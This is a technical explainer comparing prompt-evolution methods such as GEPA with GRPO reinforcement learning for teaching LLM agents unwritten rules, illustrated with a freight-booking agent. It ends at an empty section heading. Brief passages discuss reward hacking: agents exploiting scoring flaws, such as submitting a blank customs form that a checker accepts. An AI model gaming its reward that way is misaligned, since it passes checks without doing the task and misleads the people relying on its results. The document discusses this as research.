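# Teaching Constraints to LLM Agents: Prompt Evolution Compared with Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning

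## The task: an agent that must learn rules from trial and error

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to do a job over several steps. At each step, the model picks an action, usually a call to a tool such as a database or a booking system. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model for the next step. Most of the work that companies give to agents comes with rules. Often nobody has written those rules where the agent can read them, so the agent can learn them only from its own successes and failures.

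Developers have two main ways of turning that record into better behaviour. In reflective prompt evolution, a language model reads the failed attempts and rewrites the agent's English instructions but leaves the agent's network unchanged. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, training keeps the instructions fixed and adjusts the network's billions of weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Either method can produce an agent that follows a rule, but researchers disagree about how many trials each needs and how well the learned behaviour holds up when rules change or combine in new ways.

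### Prompts, weights and rollouts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, define the problem in terms that fit both methods. (GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is their own prompt evolution method, and the one that researchers most often compare with reinforcement learning.) A system Φ consists of one or more model calls plus ordinary code that decides which call comes next. Each call has a prompt, meaning the instructions and any worked examples that the model reads along with the task, and it has weights, the numbers inside the network. Write Π for all the prompts and Θ for all the weights. A task is a pair (x, m), where x is the input and m is whatever the evaluator needs for grading, such as a correct answer or a set of tests. A metric μ turns the system's output into a score from 0 to 1. One run of the system on one task, together with its grading, is a rollout. The goal is then:

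*choose Π and Θ to maximise the average of μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) over the distribution of tasks, using at most B rollouts*

Researchers estimate this average using tasks they held back from training. Prompt evolution searches over the prompts, Π, while keeping the model weights, Θ, frozen. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the policy-gradient method in the GEPA comparison, changes Θ.

A constraint is a rule that limits which actions or outputs are acceptable. In this scheme, constraints are represented only through μ, which assigns lower scores to outputs that break them. A score of 0 alone doesn't show which rule the agent broke. Many evaluators also produce more detailed feedback while computing the score, such as a compiler error or a list of failed checks. Agrawal and colleagues pass this text to the model that rewrites the prompt, while GRPO uses only the score.

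An agent can also keep what it has learned outside its prompt and weights. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improvement of the model's internal capabilities from agents that adapt through tools, memory and feedback. Some agents use memory to store their rules in a table outside the prompt and look them up when needed. Their weights stay frozen, as in prompt evolution, but a lookup table can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to how well a model writes instructions.

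### A shipping agent

Suppose an agent books freight for a company. An order may involve hazardous goods, express delivery, a destination in the EU, or any mixture of these. Each condition has one rule of its own, an atomic rule. Hazardous goods go by sea. Express orders go by air. For EU destinations the agent must file a customs declaration before it books. (Real freight law is messier.)

| Conditions on the order | Correct booking |
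|---|---|
| Hazardous | By sea |
| Express | By air |
| EU | Declaration first, then any transport |
| Hazardous + EU | Declaration first, then by sea |
| Express + EU | Declaration first, then by air |
| Hazardous + express | By sea, because safety overrides speed |
| All three | Declaration first, then by sea |

Three conditions give seven possible combinations and ten give 1,023, so training on all of them is impractical. An agent that has learned the atomic rules would ideally work out the rest. This is plausible for hazardous goods going to the EU, since both rules can be applied together. Hazardous express shipments are harder because the two rules contradict each other, and an agent that has only seen conditions one at a time has no evidence about which rule should win. It also needs a priority order, which could come from training, general knowledge or its designers.

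The example is modeled on *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026), an agent framework that keeps learned rules in a table and retrieves them by exact match. Its logistics tasks use condition codes such as SAFE, FAST and EURO. The designer ranks safety above compliance and compliance above preferences. Shahmansoori proves that N atomic rules are enough to construct a candidate answer for each of their 2^N − 1 combinations, but the answers are correct only if the designer's ranking matches the real one. A language model resolves ties between rules of equal rank.

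### Hidden constraints and stated constraints

A constraint is hidden if the agent has to infer it from failures. For example, a shipping agent receives an express order for 200 litres of solvent to Lyon and books a flight, but the booking system returns "rejected". The constraint would be stated if the request or instructions included the rule "solvent must go by sea". The agent would then only have to obey the rule, without having to discover it first.

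The rules in Shahmansoori's tasks are at the most hidden end of the range. In most of them, the right answer for each set of conditions is set by a hash function, which turns its input into an arbitrary but fixed value, so the conditions give no clue to the answer. The error codes are also deliberately vague. Shahmansoori calls this a stress test and grants that less exact methods may do better where conditions and answers are related in meaning. They are related in ordinary freight, and a language model's training data includes plenty about solvents and aeroplanes. General knowledge can also mislead an agent. In one of Shahmansoori's domains, the correct choice was "salesforce-backup", but a comparison agent picked the familiar "salesforce" on all five attempts.

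IFBench, a benchmark for instruction following, is the standard example of a task with explicitly stated constraints. Its requests include constraints on the output, such as "answer only with yes or no" or using some word at least three times.

How long a constraint stays hidden depends on the feedback text. If the booking system replies "rejected: hazardous goods may not fly", the constraint is hidden for only one attempt, but if the reply is "error 41", it may stay hidden for dozens. A comparison in which one method reads the sentence and the other receives only a zero therefore partly measures the effect of that extra information.

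### Learning a rule, and learning to follow rules

Studies of "learning constraints" cover two kinds of learning. An agent can learn a fact about one company's orders, such as "Solvent goes by sea." It can also learn a habit, such as "List every requirement in the request and check the draft against each one," which is useful for any stated constraint but nearly useless for a hidden one. An agent can learn either kind through prompt evolution or reinforcement learning.

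IFBench tests the habit, because its test set has 58 constraints that do not occur in the training data, and a prompt that only restated the training constraints would not help with them. Agrawal and colleagues also built part of the habit into their system by hand, which first answers the request, then makes a second model call to rewrite the answer to fit the constraints. Shahmansoori's experiments test the facts instead, so a good result in one kind of study is weak evidence about the other.

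The word "unseen" can also mean two things. Say the shipping agent has trained on hazardous, express and EU orders, one condition at a time. An order for hazardous goods to the EU is then an unseen combination, because the agent has evidence about each part but hasn't had to put them together. An order for refrigerated goods is an unseen constraint. If the refrigeration rule is hidden, the training record contains no evidence about it, and the agent's first attempt is a guess with some help from general knowledge. If the rule is stated, a well-trained agent might comply straight away. IFBench measures performance on unseen stated constraints. Shahmansoori's second experiment, which trains on single conditions and tests on pairs and triples, measures performance on unseen combinations of hidden constraints.

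### Why the studies seem to disagree

Published comparisons have produced mixed results. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA outperformed GRPO on most of their tasks with far fewer rollouts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studies tasks where an agent can exploit a scoring flaw to earn reward without doing the job properly, and reports that GEPA can trail reinforcement learning on them. One explanation it offers is exploration, since GEPA makes a few large changes to a prompt while reinforcement learning takes many small steps.

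Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests separating which behaviours a method can express, how efficiently its search finds them, and how much information the feedback carries. Differences in the model, the strength of the optimiser and the accounting of compute can further confuse comparisons. Wahi ran no new language-model experiments, so this sensible diagnosis still needs testing, but it fits the two results above. A model that reflects on a few rejected bookings will readily write "hazardous goods go by sea". It is less likely to propose submitting a blank customs form because the checker happens to accept one, whereas thousands of random variations may well find that behaviour.

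Some disagreements arise from labels. In *p1* (2026), the baseline called "RL" uses reinforcement learning to search for a better prompt, so a gap between GEPA and "RL" there is not evidence about how learning through text compares with updating weights. Shahmansoori writes that reinforcement learning needs 100 or more encounters with each type of error, against about three for PRECEPT, but ran no reinforcement learning agent. Both comparison agents in those experiments store their lessons as text. The figure of 100 is an assumption and should not count as measured evidence for either method.

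### What to measure

Sample efficiency is the performance an agent reaches for a given number of rollouts, so it depends on which rollouts are counted. Agrawal and colleagues used most of GEPA's rollouts for validation, which only serves to choose among candidate prompts. Their full budgets on the open model Qwen3 8B ran from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per task. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts, the ones that supply feedback for rewriting prompts, to reach its best performance. Either count is defensible, though a developer who has to pay for the validation runs will care about the larger one.

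Rollout counts also don't convert neatly into running time. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, propose a prompt optimiser that builds a pool of candidates and then validates only some of them. In their main comparison, it used 6,000 validation evaluations on most benchmarks against GEPA's 9,000, with the work of building the pool counted separately. They also timed both methods at an equal number of full validation passes. Their method was faster in eight of ten cases, but on one set of graduate-level questions it took about 140 minutes to GEPA's 128. The size of a method's lead can also depend on which resource is held equal. *AgentGrad* (2026), which presents a prompt optimiser for teams of agents, reports a lead over GEPA of 5.29 points at equal running time and 3.26 points at equal token use (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill).

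Dollar cost would be the natural measure for comparing prompt evolution with weight training, but it is mostly unreported. Agrawal and colleagues report spending $86 on their GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model on which they did not run GRPO. Rollout counts leave out the calls GEPA makes to the reflecting model and the computation GRPO needs to update weights. A long prompt also adds to the cost of every later use.

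First-try success, the share of tasks an agent solves before any retry, is the most informative score for rule learning. Shahmansoori's logistics domain has four possible answers, so an agent that guesses without knowing the rules gets about a quarter of tasks right on the first try and, if it never repeats a failed choice, all of them by the fourth. On orders with three conditions, one of the comparison agents solved 43% of tasks on the first try and 97% eventually. The 97% mostly reflects the small number of options. Eventual success can be high even when an agent has learned very little about how the rules combine, particularly on unseen combinations.

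Rule drift is a change in the correct rules after the agent has learned the old ones. For example, customs might start to require the EU declaration after booking instead of before. First-try success on EU orders then drops, and recovery is the number of further rollouts the agent needs to return to its earlier success rate. Shahmansoori tests this by training under one mapping from conditions to answers, switching to another, and scoring each successive encounter with the same conditions. A full test of recovery would also check the rules that did not change, because an agent could relearn the customs rule but start breaking the rule against shipping solvent by air.

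### History

Automatic search for plain-language instructions dates from 2022, when a method called APE had a language model write candidate instructions from worked examples. In 2023, Reflexion added verbal reflection, in which the agent writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads the note on its next trial. ProTeGi, also from 2023, used written criticism to revise the prompt itself.

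GRPO was introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning, and by mid-2025 researchers were using up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts to train with it. The GEPA paper of July 2025 compared GEPA with GRPO on the same tasks, and the conference version by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) reports that GEPA outperformed GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points. GEPA has since become the standard baseline for newer prompt optimisers. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) reports that one of these, ReAPO, was competitive with GEPA while using 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts.

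## How prompt evolution turns failures into written rules

GEPA repeatedly edits an agent's prompt and keeps an edit only if the agent then does better on the tasks that led to it. Most newer optimisers use the same cycle but change one part, usually how they choose which prompt to edit or what evidence they give the model that writes the edit.

### One round of GEPA

The developer first divides the tasks into two sets. The feedback set supplies attempts for the model to read, and the selection set supplies only scores for comparing prompts. For IFBench, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 feedback tasks and 300 selection tasks. GEPA scores the starting prompt on the whole selection set, then repeats these steps until it runs out of rollouts:

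1. Pick a parent from the pool of prompts found so far.
2. If the agent makes several model calls, each with its own prompt, pick one of those prompts to revise. GEPA takes them in turn.
3. Run the agent on a small batch of feedback tasks (three, in these experiments) and record what went into and came out of the chosen call, including its reasoning. The evaluator returns a score and feedback text for each task.
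4. Show the current prompt and these records to a reflection model, which writes a new prompt.
5. Run the agent with the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score has not improved, discard the new prompt.
6. If it has improved, add the new prompt to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.

When the budget is gone, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

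Step 5 filters edits using few rollouts. With 300 selection tasks, a rejected edit uses six rollouts and an accepted one uses 306. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, GEPA had 6,871 rollouts, enough for at most 21 accepted edits. Some rounds produce no edit. Zhou and Cheng point out that GEPA uses rollouts on the parent even when every answer in the batch is correct. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks will get such a batch about half the time.

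Short standing instructions tell the reflection model to work out what the task requires, write down any niche facts the agent might not otherwise have, and include any general strategy that worked. Hidden constraints count as niche facts if the evidence reveals them. On IFBench, the feedback text listed which constraints the answer had met and which it had broken. On PUPA, where an agent has to get help from an outside model without leaking the user's personal details, the feedback only broke the score down into answer quality and leakage.

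### A rejected shipment

Suppose the freight agent's prompt is "Book transport for each order. Pick the cheapest option that meets the delivery date." GEPA draws three orders:

| Order | Agent's booking | Feedback text |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent to Singapore | Air | Rejected: hazardous goods may not fly |
| Contracts to Toronto, express | Air | Accepted |
| Machine parts to Hamburg | Road | Rejected: no customs declaration on file |

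A good reflection model might produce this:

> Book transport for each order. Hazardous goods go by sea. If the destination is in the EU, file a customs declaration before booking. Otherwise, pick the cheapest option that meets the delivery date.

The agent now gets all three orders right instead of one, so the new prompt goes on to the selection set. (The "otherwise" is a little clumsy, since EU orders still need a sensible choice of transport. Real prompts have flaws like this too.)

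The reflection model could also have written "All liquids go by sea." That rule would fix the solvent order just as well, but it would also send olive oil by sea for no reason. The batch test can't detect this because the batch contains no olive oil. The selection set might detect it, but only if it includes a harmless liquid that needs to travel some other way.

Now suppose the feedback on the solvent was only "error 41". From the failed flight to Singapore, the model may infer that Singapore doesn't accept air freight. The rule "Orders to Singapore go by sea" passes the batch test. To find out whether the solvent or the destination caused the failure, GEPA needs an order that has only one of them, such as textiles to Singapore or solvent to Toronto.

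Published prompts show similar clutter. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a competing optimiser, prints a prompt that GEPA wrote for judging the sentiment of tweets. It includes advice to double-check ambiguous cases, which could go in any prompt, and a note that "not bad" is positive, which seems to have been added after a single failure. ESPO's own prompt was about 40% shorter and scored 6.18 points higher. Still, GEPA improved greatly on the deliberately poor prompt that both methods started from, raising the average score across ESPO's tasks from 31.12% to 70.91%.

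An evolved prompt can also perform worse than the original. In one test in *MAGE* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation for systems with several components, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the unoptimised starting prompt. *MAGE* attributes this to overfitting to a small training set, and treats it as a risk for any optimiser that learns mainly from failures. If the reflection model is given only a few dozen orders, it can write rules that fit those orders but few others.

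### Selection by best score on each task

GEPA chooses a parent prompt by comparing scores on each selection task, rather than simply taking the prompt with the best average. For each task, it finds the prompt or prompts with the highest score. It then drops any prompt that is dominated, meaning another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It picks a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt has the highest score.

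The freight agent might have one of three prompts. Prompt A has the rules for hazardous and express orders. Prompt B has only the rule about EU declarations, and the agent otherwise books a lorry. With Prompt C, the agent sends everything by sea. Each order's score is the share of the applicable rules that the agent followed.

| Prompt | Hazardous | EU | Express | Hazardous + EU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
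| A | **1** | 0 | **1** | **0.5** | 0.625 |
| B | 0 | **1** | 0 | **0.5** | 0.375 |
| C | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.375 |

C ties for best on two orders, but A scores the same as C on three orders and higher on the express order, so GEPA drops C. A ties for best on three orders and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B and C have the same average, but GEPA keeps B because it is the only prompt that gets the EU order right.

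In an example this small, a search that always revised A would soon encounter a failed EU order and add the declaration rule anyway. Keeping a diverse set of prompts matters more when the leading prompt stops improving. Agrawal and colleagues show a run that always revised the best prompt, found one improvement early, and then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it.

Another experiment on Qwen3 8B changed only the rule for selecting prompts. One of the alternatives, beam search, keeps the top four prompts. In HoVer, one of the four benchmarks, the agent must find the documents needed to check a claim.

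| Selection rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | |
| Best average only | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 5.11 |
| Best on each task | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 12.44 |

Selection by task won on all four benchmarks, which is decent evidence that it helps. The 12.44-point gain is weaker evidence about learning constraints, because most of it came from the two document-search benchmarks. On IFBench, the benchmark made of stated constraints, the gain was only 1.71 points, which could be due to chance. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on IFBench with three random seeds and the same model, though with its extended reasoning switched off, and found a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The IFBench score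 of 30.44 is more striking, because it shows that always revising the best prompt left the agent clearly worse at following instructions than when it started.

### Merging two lines of descent

Suppose the freight agent makes two model calls, one to choose transport and one to handle paperwork. Prompt A came from edits to the transport instructions, and prompt B came from edits to the paperwork instructions. GEPA can merge them by taking the transport instructions from A and the paperwork instructions from B. The merged agent sends hazardous EU orders by sea with a declaration, so it scores 1 on orders where each parent scored 0.5. This can happen even if the reflection model never received a failure on such an order.

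GEPA allows a merge only if the two candidates share an ancestor, neither descends from the other, and neither scores below the ancestor. At least one call must have changed in one candidate and stayed the same in the other. If both candidates changed the same call, GEPA takes the higher-scoring candidate's version. The merged candidate must then beat both parents on a sample of selection tasks. An agent with a single prompt has nothing to merge. Merging also can't resolve the conflict between the rules for hazardous and express orders, because both rules are in A's transport instructions and neither has priority.

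In the GEPA experiments, merging raised the average score by 1.14 points with GPT-4.1 mini and lowered it by 2.45 points with Qwen3 8B. On IFBench with Qwen3 8B, the score fell from 38.61 to 28.23, well below the starting prompt's score. Agrawal and colleagues suspected that the merges were badly timed. Zhao and colleagues tested that idea by combining three rules for when to merge with three ways of resolving conflicts, on five benchmarks and two models. For every pairing of model and benchmark, at least one of the nine settings beat GEPA without merging.

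That is less impressive than it sounds, because the best of nine noisy results will often beat a single baseline by luck. Even without merging, GEPA's scores had standard deviations of 4 to 5 points between seeds on HotpotQA and on another set of multi-document questions. Zhao and colleagues found that the winning setting often changed with the seed, and that the large failures they reran mostly went away. Their more consistent finding is that most of the improvement came from reflection. With Qwen3 8B, the average reflection step raised the selection score about ten times as much as the average merge.

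Sixteen features of the prompt text, including similarity measures and a language model's ratings, were barely better than chance at predicting which merges GEPA would accept. Two sets of rules that seem compatible when read may still interfere when the agent follows them, so GEPA has to test the merged prompt by running it.

### Blaming the right cause

A shipment can fail for several reasons. The agent may have ignored a rule when it made the transport call, or the rule may be missing from the prompt. The agent may also have been unlucky and would have succeeded on a second run. Or the booking system could be broken, in which case adding a rule would be a mistake.

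GEPA relies on the reflection model to work out which call caused a failure, but it revises the calls' prompts in turn, which makes this harder. After a transport error, the next prompt due for revision may be the paperwork prompt. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) handles a similar problem in an agent with one module that describes the scene and another that chooses actions. Its reflection model is instructed to identify which module was at fault, and to make no edit if the environment caused the failure or if the evidence fits both modules equally well.

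Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of diagnosis helps in *Reflective Context Learning*. Their agents keep rules in a playbook, a list of separate entries that a model can add, change or delete. The baseline was a simplified version of ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), which edits the playbook after reading a failure. They then added a structured diagnosis to the baseline. For each failure, the reflection model had to name the root cause and the missing guidance, and classify the failure as a gap in the playbook that an edit could fix, random variation between runs, or a task the agent couldn't do. Adding the diagnosis improved on the baseline in seven of eight combinations of agent model and test set.

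Successful attempts also help identify what caused a failure. If a shipment of solvent to Singapore by air fails and a shipment of textiles by the same route succeeds, the destination is not the problem. Vassilyev and colleagues ran each task several times with the same playbook so that the reflection model could compare a success with a failure. On RewardBench2, where the agent ranks answers by quality, this raised the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano agent's score from 62.7% under the baseline to 77.8%. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) looks for an earlier success on the same task, but includes one only if it is a reliable guide. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses successes on similar tasks, partly to show which behaviour an edit should preserve, and reports a rise from 51.4% to 60.4% on HotpotQA after one repair.

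Agents can't always repeat a task. A company, for example, can't ship the same drum of solvent three times. Hu's Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), studied agents that meet each task only once and have to apply lessons from it to different tasks. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps, the tasks are related and the same interfaces recur, which makes it easier to reuse lessons. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tool-use tasks, ACE gave no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt.

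Hu then audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed and found problems in the benchmark itself in all 74. Only 35 also had a well-supported fault in the agent. For the other 39, an optimiser that blamed the agent for every failure would have been writing rules in response to benchmark problems. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, the audit does not estimate how much of Toolathlon is faulty. It also does not prove that misplaced blame caused the poor result with ACE. Company systems have bugs too, and a booking that fails because a server timed out looks much like one that fails because it breaks a hidden rule.

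### Starting prompts, traces and batches

Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design, including simple prompt tuning. They suspect setting up the learning loop is harder than it looks. They separately tested the effects of the starting point, the length of trace the optimising model reads, and the number of attempts it reads at once. These tests used an optimiser called OptoPrime, and most of their experiments edited code instead of prompts, so the results apply to GEPA only by analogy.

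The best starting point varied by task. When the model improved machine-learning programs, starting from one long function worked better for predicting house prices, while starting from several short functions produced the best single program on another prediction task. The best trace length also varied. For programs that play Atari games, reading a longer stretch of play before each edit worked better than reading a single step in four of eight games and worse in the other four. Only a long trace shows delayed consequences. For the freight agent, a missing declaration might cause trouble several steps after the booking, and a reflection model that saw only the last step would have little chance of finding the cause.

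The batch-size experiment optimised a prompt and the code that extracts the answer on eight hard reasoning tasks. One attempt per edit was best on three tasks, three attempts on another three, and five attempts on the other two. Every setting got the same number of edits, so the largest batch used five times as many attempts as the smallest, but it wasn't consistently the best. Many of the differences between settings are small compared with the variation over three trials.

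More attempts per edit and longer traces compete for space in the model's input. Nie and colleagues write the total length *C*, in tokens, as

*C ≈ c_code + B(c_task + c_step L)*

where *B* is the number of tasks, *L* is the number of steps shown from each, and the *c* terms are the lengths of the code under revision, one task description and one step. They suggest setting *L* to about two-thirds of *c_task / c_step*, so that the steps shown from a task take up about two-thirds as much room as its description. They fitted the rule on command-line tasks, where it gives eight steps, and then applied it to software engineering, where it gives 51. At each of five input lengths there, the rule's choice scored within 0.008 of the best of the three settings they tried. In the other direction it did less well, and at one length it picked a setting that scored 0.441 when another scored 0.626. It seems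 a reasonable first guess for a developer who can't afford a full search.

Vassilyev and colleagues found that a high-quality starting playbook can hide a weak optimiser. Starting from an empty playbook, the ACE baseline reached 44.2% on the harder AppWorld test, while their full method reached 72.4%. With a high-quality starting playbook, the gap was only 0.9 points. Batching again had mixed effects. With the Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite agent, reading three failures per edit instead of one raised the score by 5.4 points on the easier AppWorld test but lowered it by 6.0 points on a web research benchmark. The researchers suggest that the web failures had little in common, so the editing model had to reconcile competing recommendations.

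They also tracked 57 AppWorld tasks throughout training and saw agents lose abilities they had recently gained. Even in the most stable configuration, the agent failed an average of 12.3% of the tasks after having solved them within the last five rounds. This can happen when a new entry contradicts an old one, or when an edit for an unusual case overwrites a rule that worked. Keeping a running record of past changes and the reasons for them helped the agent eventually recover 92% of the lost tasks.

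### Agents that run the whole search

GEPA follows a fixed order of steps and a fixed rule for choosing parents, while some newer optimisers leave such decisions to an agent. In ReAPO, the method from *Simplicity is Enough*, one agent evaluates a prompt on the whole training set, examines up to 15 of the worst results, and traces each error to the call most likely to have caused it. It then revises the prompt and usually goes back to the previous version if the score drops. By default, it does five rounds of revision. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, optimising for six public benchmarks cost $17.40 in total, compared with $64.50 for GEPA.

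ReAPO repeatedly revises a single prompt, so an early mistake can persist through later revisions. On an insurance task called Claim History, an early revision told the agent to return its answer as plain text instead of using the submission tool, so some episodes ended with no answer to score. Every later revision kept that instruction. ReAPO still raised the agent's score from 57.3% to 80.2%, but GEPA reached 90.3%. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, so it can continue from one without the mistake. ReAPO beat GEPA on three of the other four company tasks, including calendar scheduling, where it scored 85.9% to GEPA's 70.0%. On the fourth, neither method improved on the starting prompt.

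The most useful ReAPO experiment for hidden constraints removed the optimiser's access to individual results and traces, leaving only the overall score. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, the agent's score fell only from 68.2% to 66.8% on HotpotQA, but from 71.1% to 36.1% on calendar scheduling, below the 51.4% of the unoptimised prompt. (The agent in this test ran on GPT-4.1 mini, hence the lower scores.) This is probably because GPT-5 already knows how to write a good prompt for a familiar public benchmark, but can't know a particular company's booking rules without seeing the failures.

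ReASearch, the system in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent more freedom. The agent chooses its own batches, returns to difficult cases, and decides when to run validation. It can write code to analyse past results, and it keeps a file of lessons. At the end, it reviews the whole history and picks or writes a final prompt, which may not be the one with the top validation score. The agent often rechecked a promising prompt on more examples before relying on it, although no fixed rule required this.

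With the same number of calls to the model under optimisation, ReASearch beat GEPA by 1.3 to 1.8 points on two mathematics benchmarks and HotpotQA. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do software work at a command line, it scored 53.33% to GEPA's 42.22%, averaged over three runs. Terminal-Bench is the closest of the four to the freight problem, because the agent acts in several steps and a failure can have many causes. The two methods differ in their whole search procedure, so the comparison does not show how much of the 11-point lead came from better diagnosis.

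## How policy gradients turn rewards into changed weights

In policy-gradient training, the agent attempts the same order several times, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actions from higher-reward attempts more probable. After enough adjustments, the agent may send solvent by sea every time, even though no rule is written down and its instructions never mention solvent.

### The policy gradient

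A policy gives a probability for each action the agent could take next, given everything it has seen so far. In an LLM agent the network computes these probabilities, so changing the weights θ changes the policy. Write π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) for the probability of action aₜ at step t after history hₜ, and J(θ) for the average reward. Training needs the gradient of J, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the average reward fastest. The trainer can't calculate it directly, because the reward comes from a booking system whose workings are unknown. The policy gradient gets around this:

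*∇J(θ) = average over attempts of [ R × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]*

R is the reward for the whole attempt. The term ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the change in weights that would most increase the probability of the action the agent took. The trainer computes this change for each action and scales it by R. The formula has no term for the booking system because its behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's weights. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) works through this derivation for agents that act over many turns.

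If every attempt earned a reward of 1, the formula would push up the probability of all of them, and these pushes would cancel out only on average. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what a typical attempt earns, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same task.

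### GRPO on eight shipping attempts

An order of solvent for Hamburg is both hazardous and bound for the EU, so the agent should file a declaration and then book by sea. The agent attempts the order eight times. It picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts differ. The reward is 1 if the agent followed both rules and 0 otherwise.

| Attempts | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
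|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Declaration, then sea | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Declaration, then air | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | No declaration, sea | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | No declaration, air | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column comes from GRPO's central formula:

*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and a failed one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token the agent wrote during it, which raises the probability of tokens in the two successes and lowers the probability of tokens in the six failures. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that with pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of a success equals √(failures / successes). A lone success in a group of eight therefore has an advantage of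 2.65, even if the agent succeeded by luck.

Two devices keep the changes small. The first is clipping, which compares each token's new probability with its probability when the agent produced the attempt. Suppose the agent gave "sea" a probability of 0.50 and the clipping limit is 20%. Once the probability reaches 0.60, the trainer stops using this batch of attempts to raise it. Clipping only has an effect if the trainer makes several updates from one batch, and *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch.

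The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. The penalty helps the agent keep its other skills, but it also pulls the agent back towards old habits, including any that training is meant to remove, such as sending solvent by air. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains an agent to solve mathematics problems with tools, leaves it out to encourage exploration.

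The original GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A long failure is therefore penalized less per token than a short one, which can lead the agent to produce longer failed attempts. Lamb and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

### Why rare successes teach slowly

Suppose the agent flies the solvent on all eight attempts. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and so is every advantage. The only thing left to change the weights is the KL penalty. Eight successes have the same effect, so GRPO can learn only from a mixed group, one with at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts is mixed with probability

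*1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G*

| Success probability p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 47% |

GRPO therefore concentrates on tasks the agent gets right some of the time, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a natural curriculum. This suits mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, but it works poorly for a hidden constraint that goes against the agent's habits, because training starts at the top of the table, where success is rare. Larger groups more often contain both successes and failures, but at p = 0.01 the agent still needs about 100 attempts, on average, for each success.

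The push is also weaker when success is rare. In very large groups, its average size is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). The square root is about 0.10 at p = 0.01 and 0.50 at p = 0.5.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures, even if the feedback text identifies the broken rule every time, whereas GEPA might need only one such failure to learn the rule.

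Unmixed groups are common. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training. Small training sets may make this worse. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned only after the researchers expanded the training set beyond 30 prompts. Training had returned to each prompt about 80 times, so they suspect that most groups had become unmixed, though they did not report the share. A company with a few dozen example orders could have the same problem.

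Two papers offer partial remedies. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a version of GRPO that keeps only mixed groups, which makes each update more informative, but the rollouts in the other groups are still wasted. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through a known correct solution, so it has less left to solve. Ordinary GRPO had left about 65% of the paper's hard problems unsolved after 16 attempts each. The freight agent could similarly start from records of accepted solvent bookings, if the company has any.

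### Putting constraints into the reward

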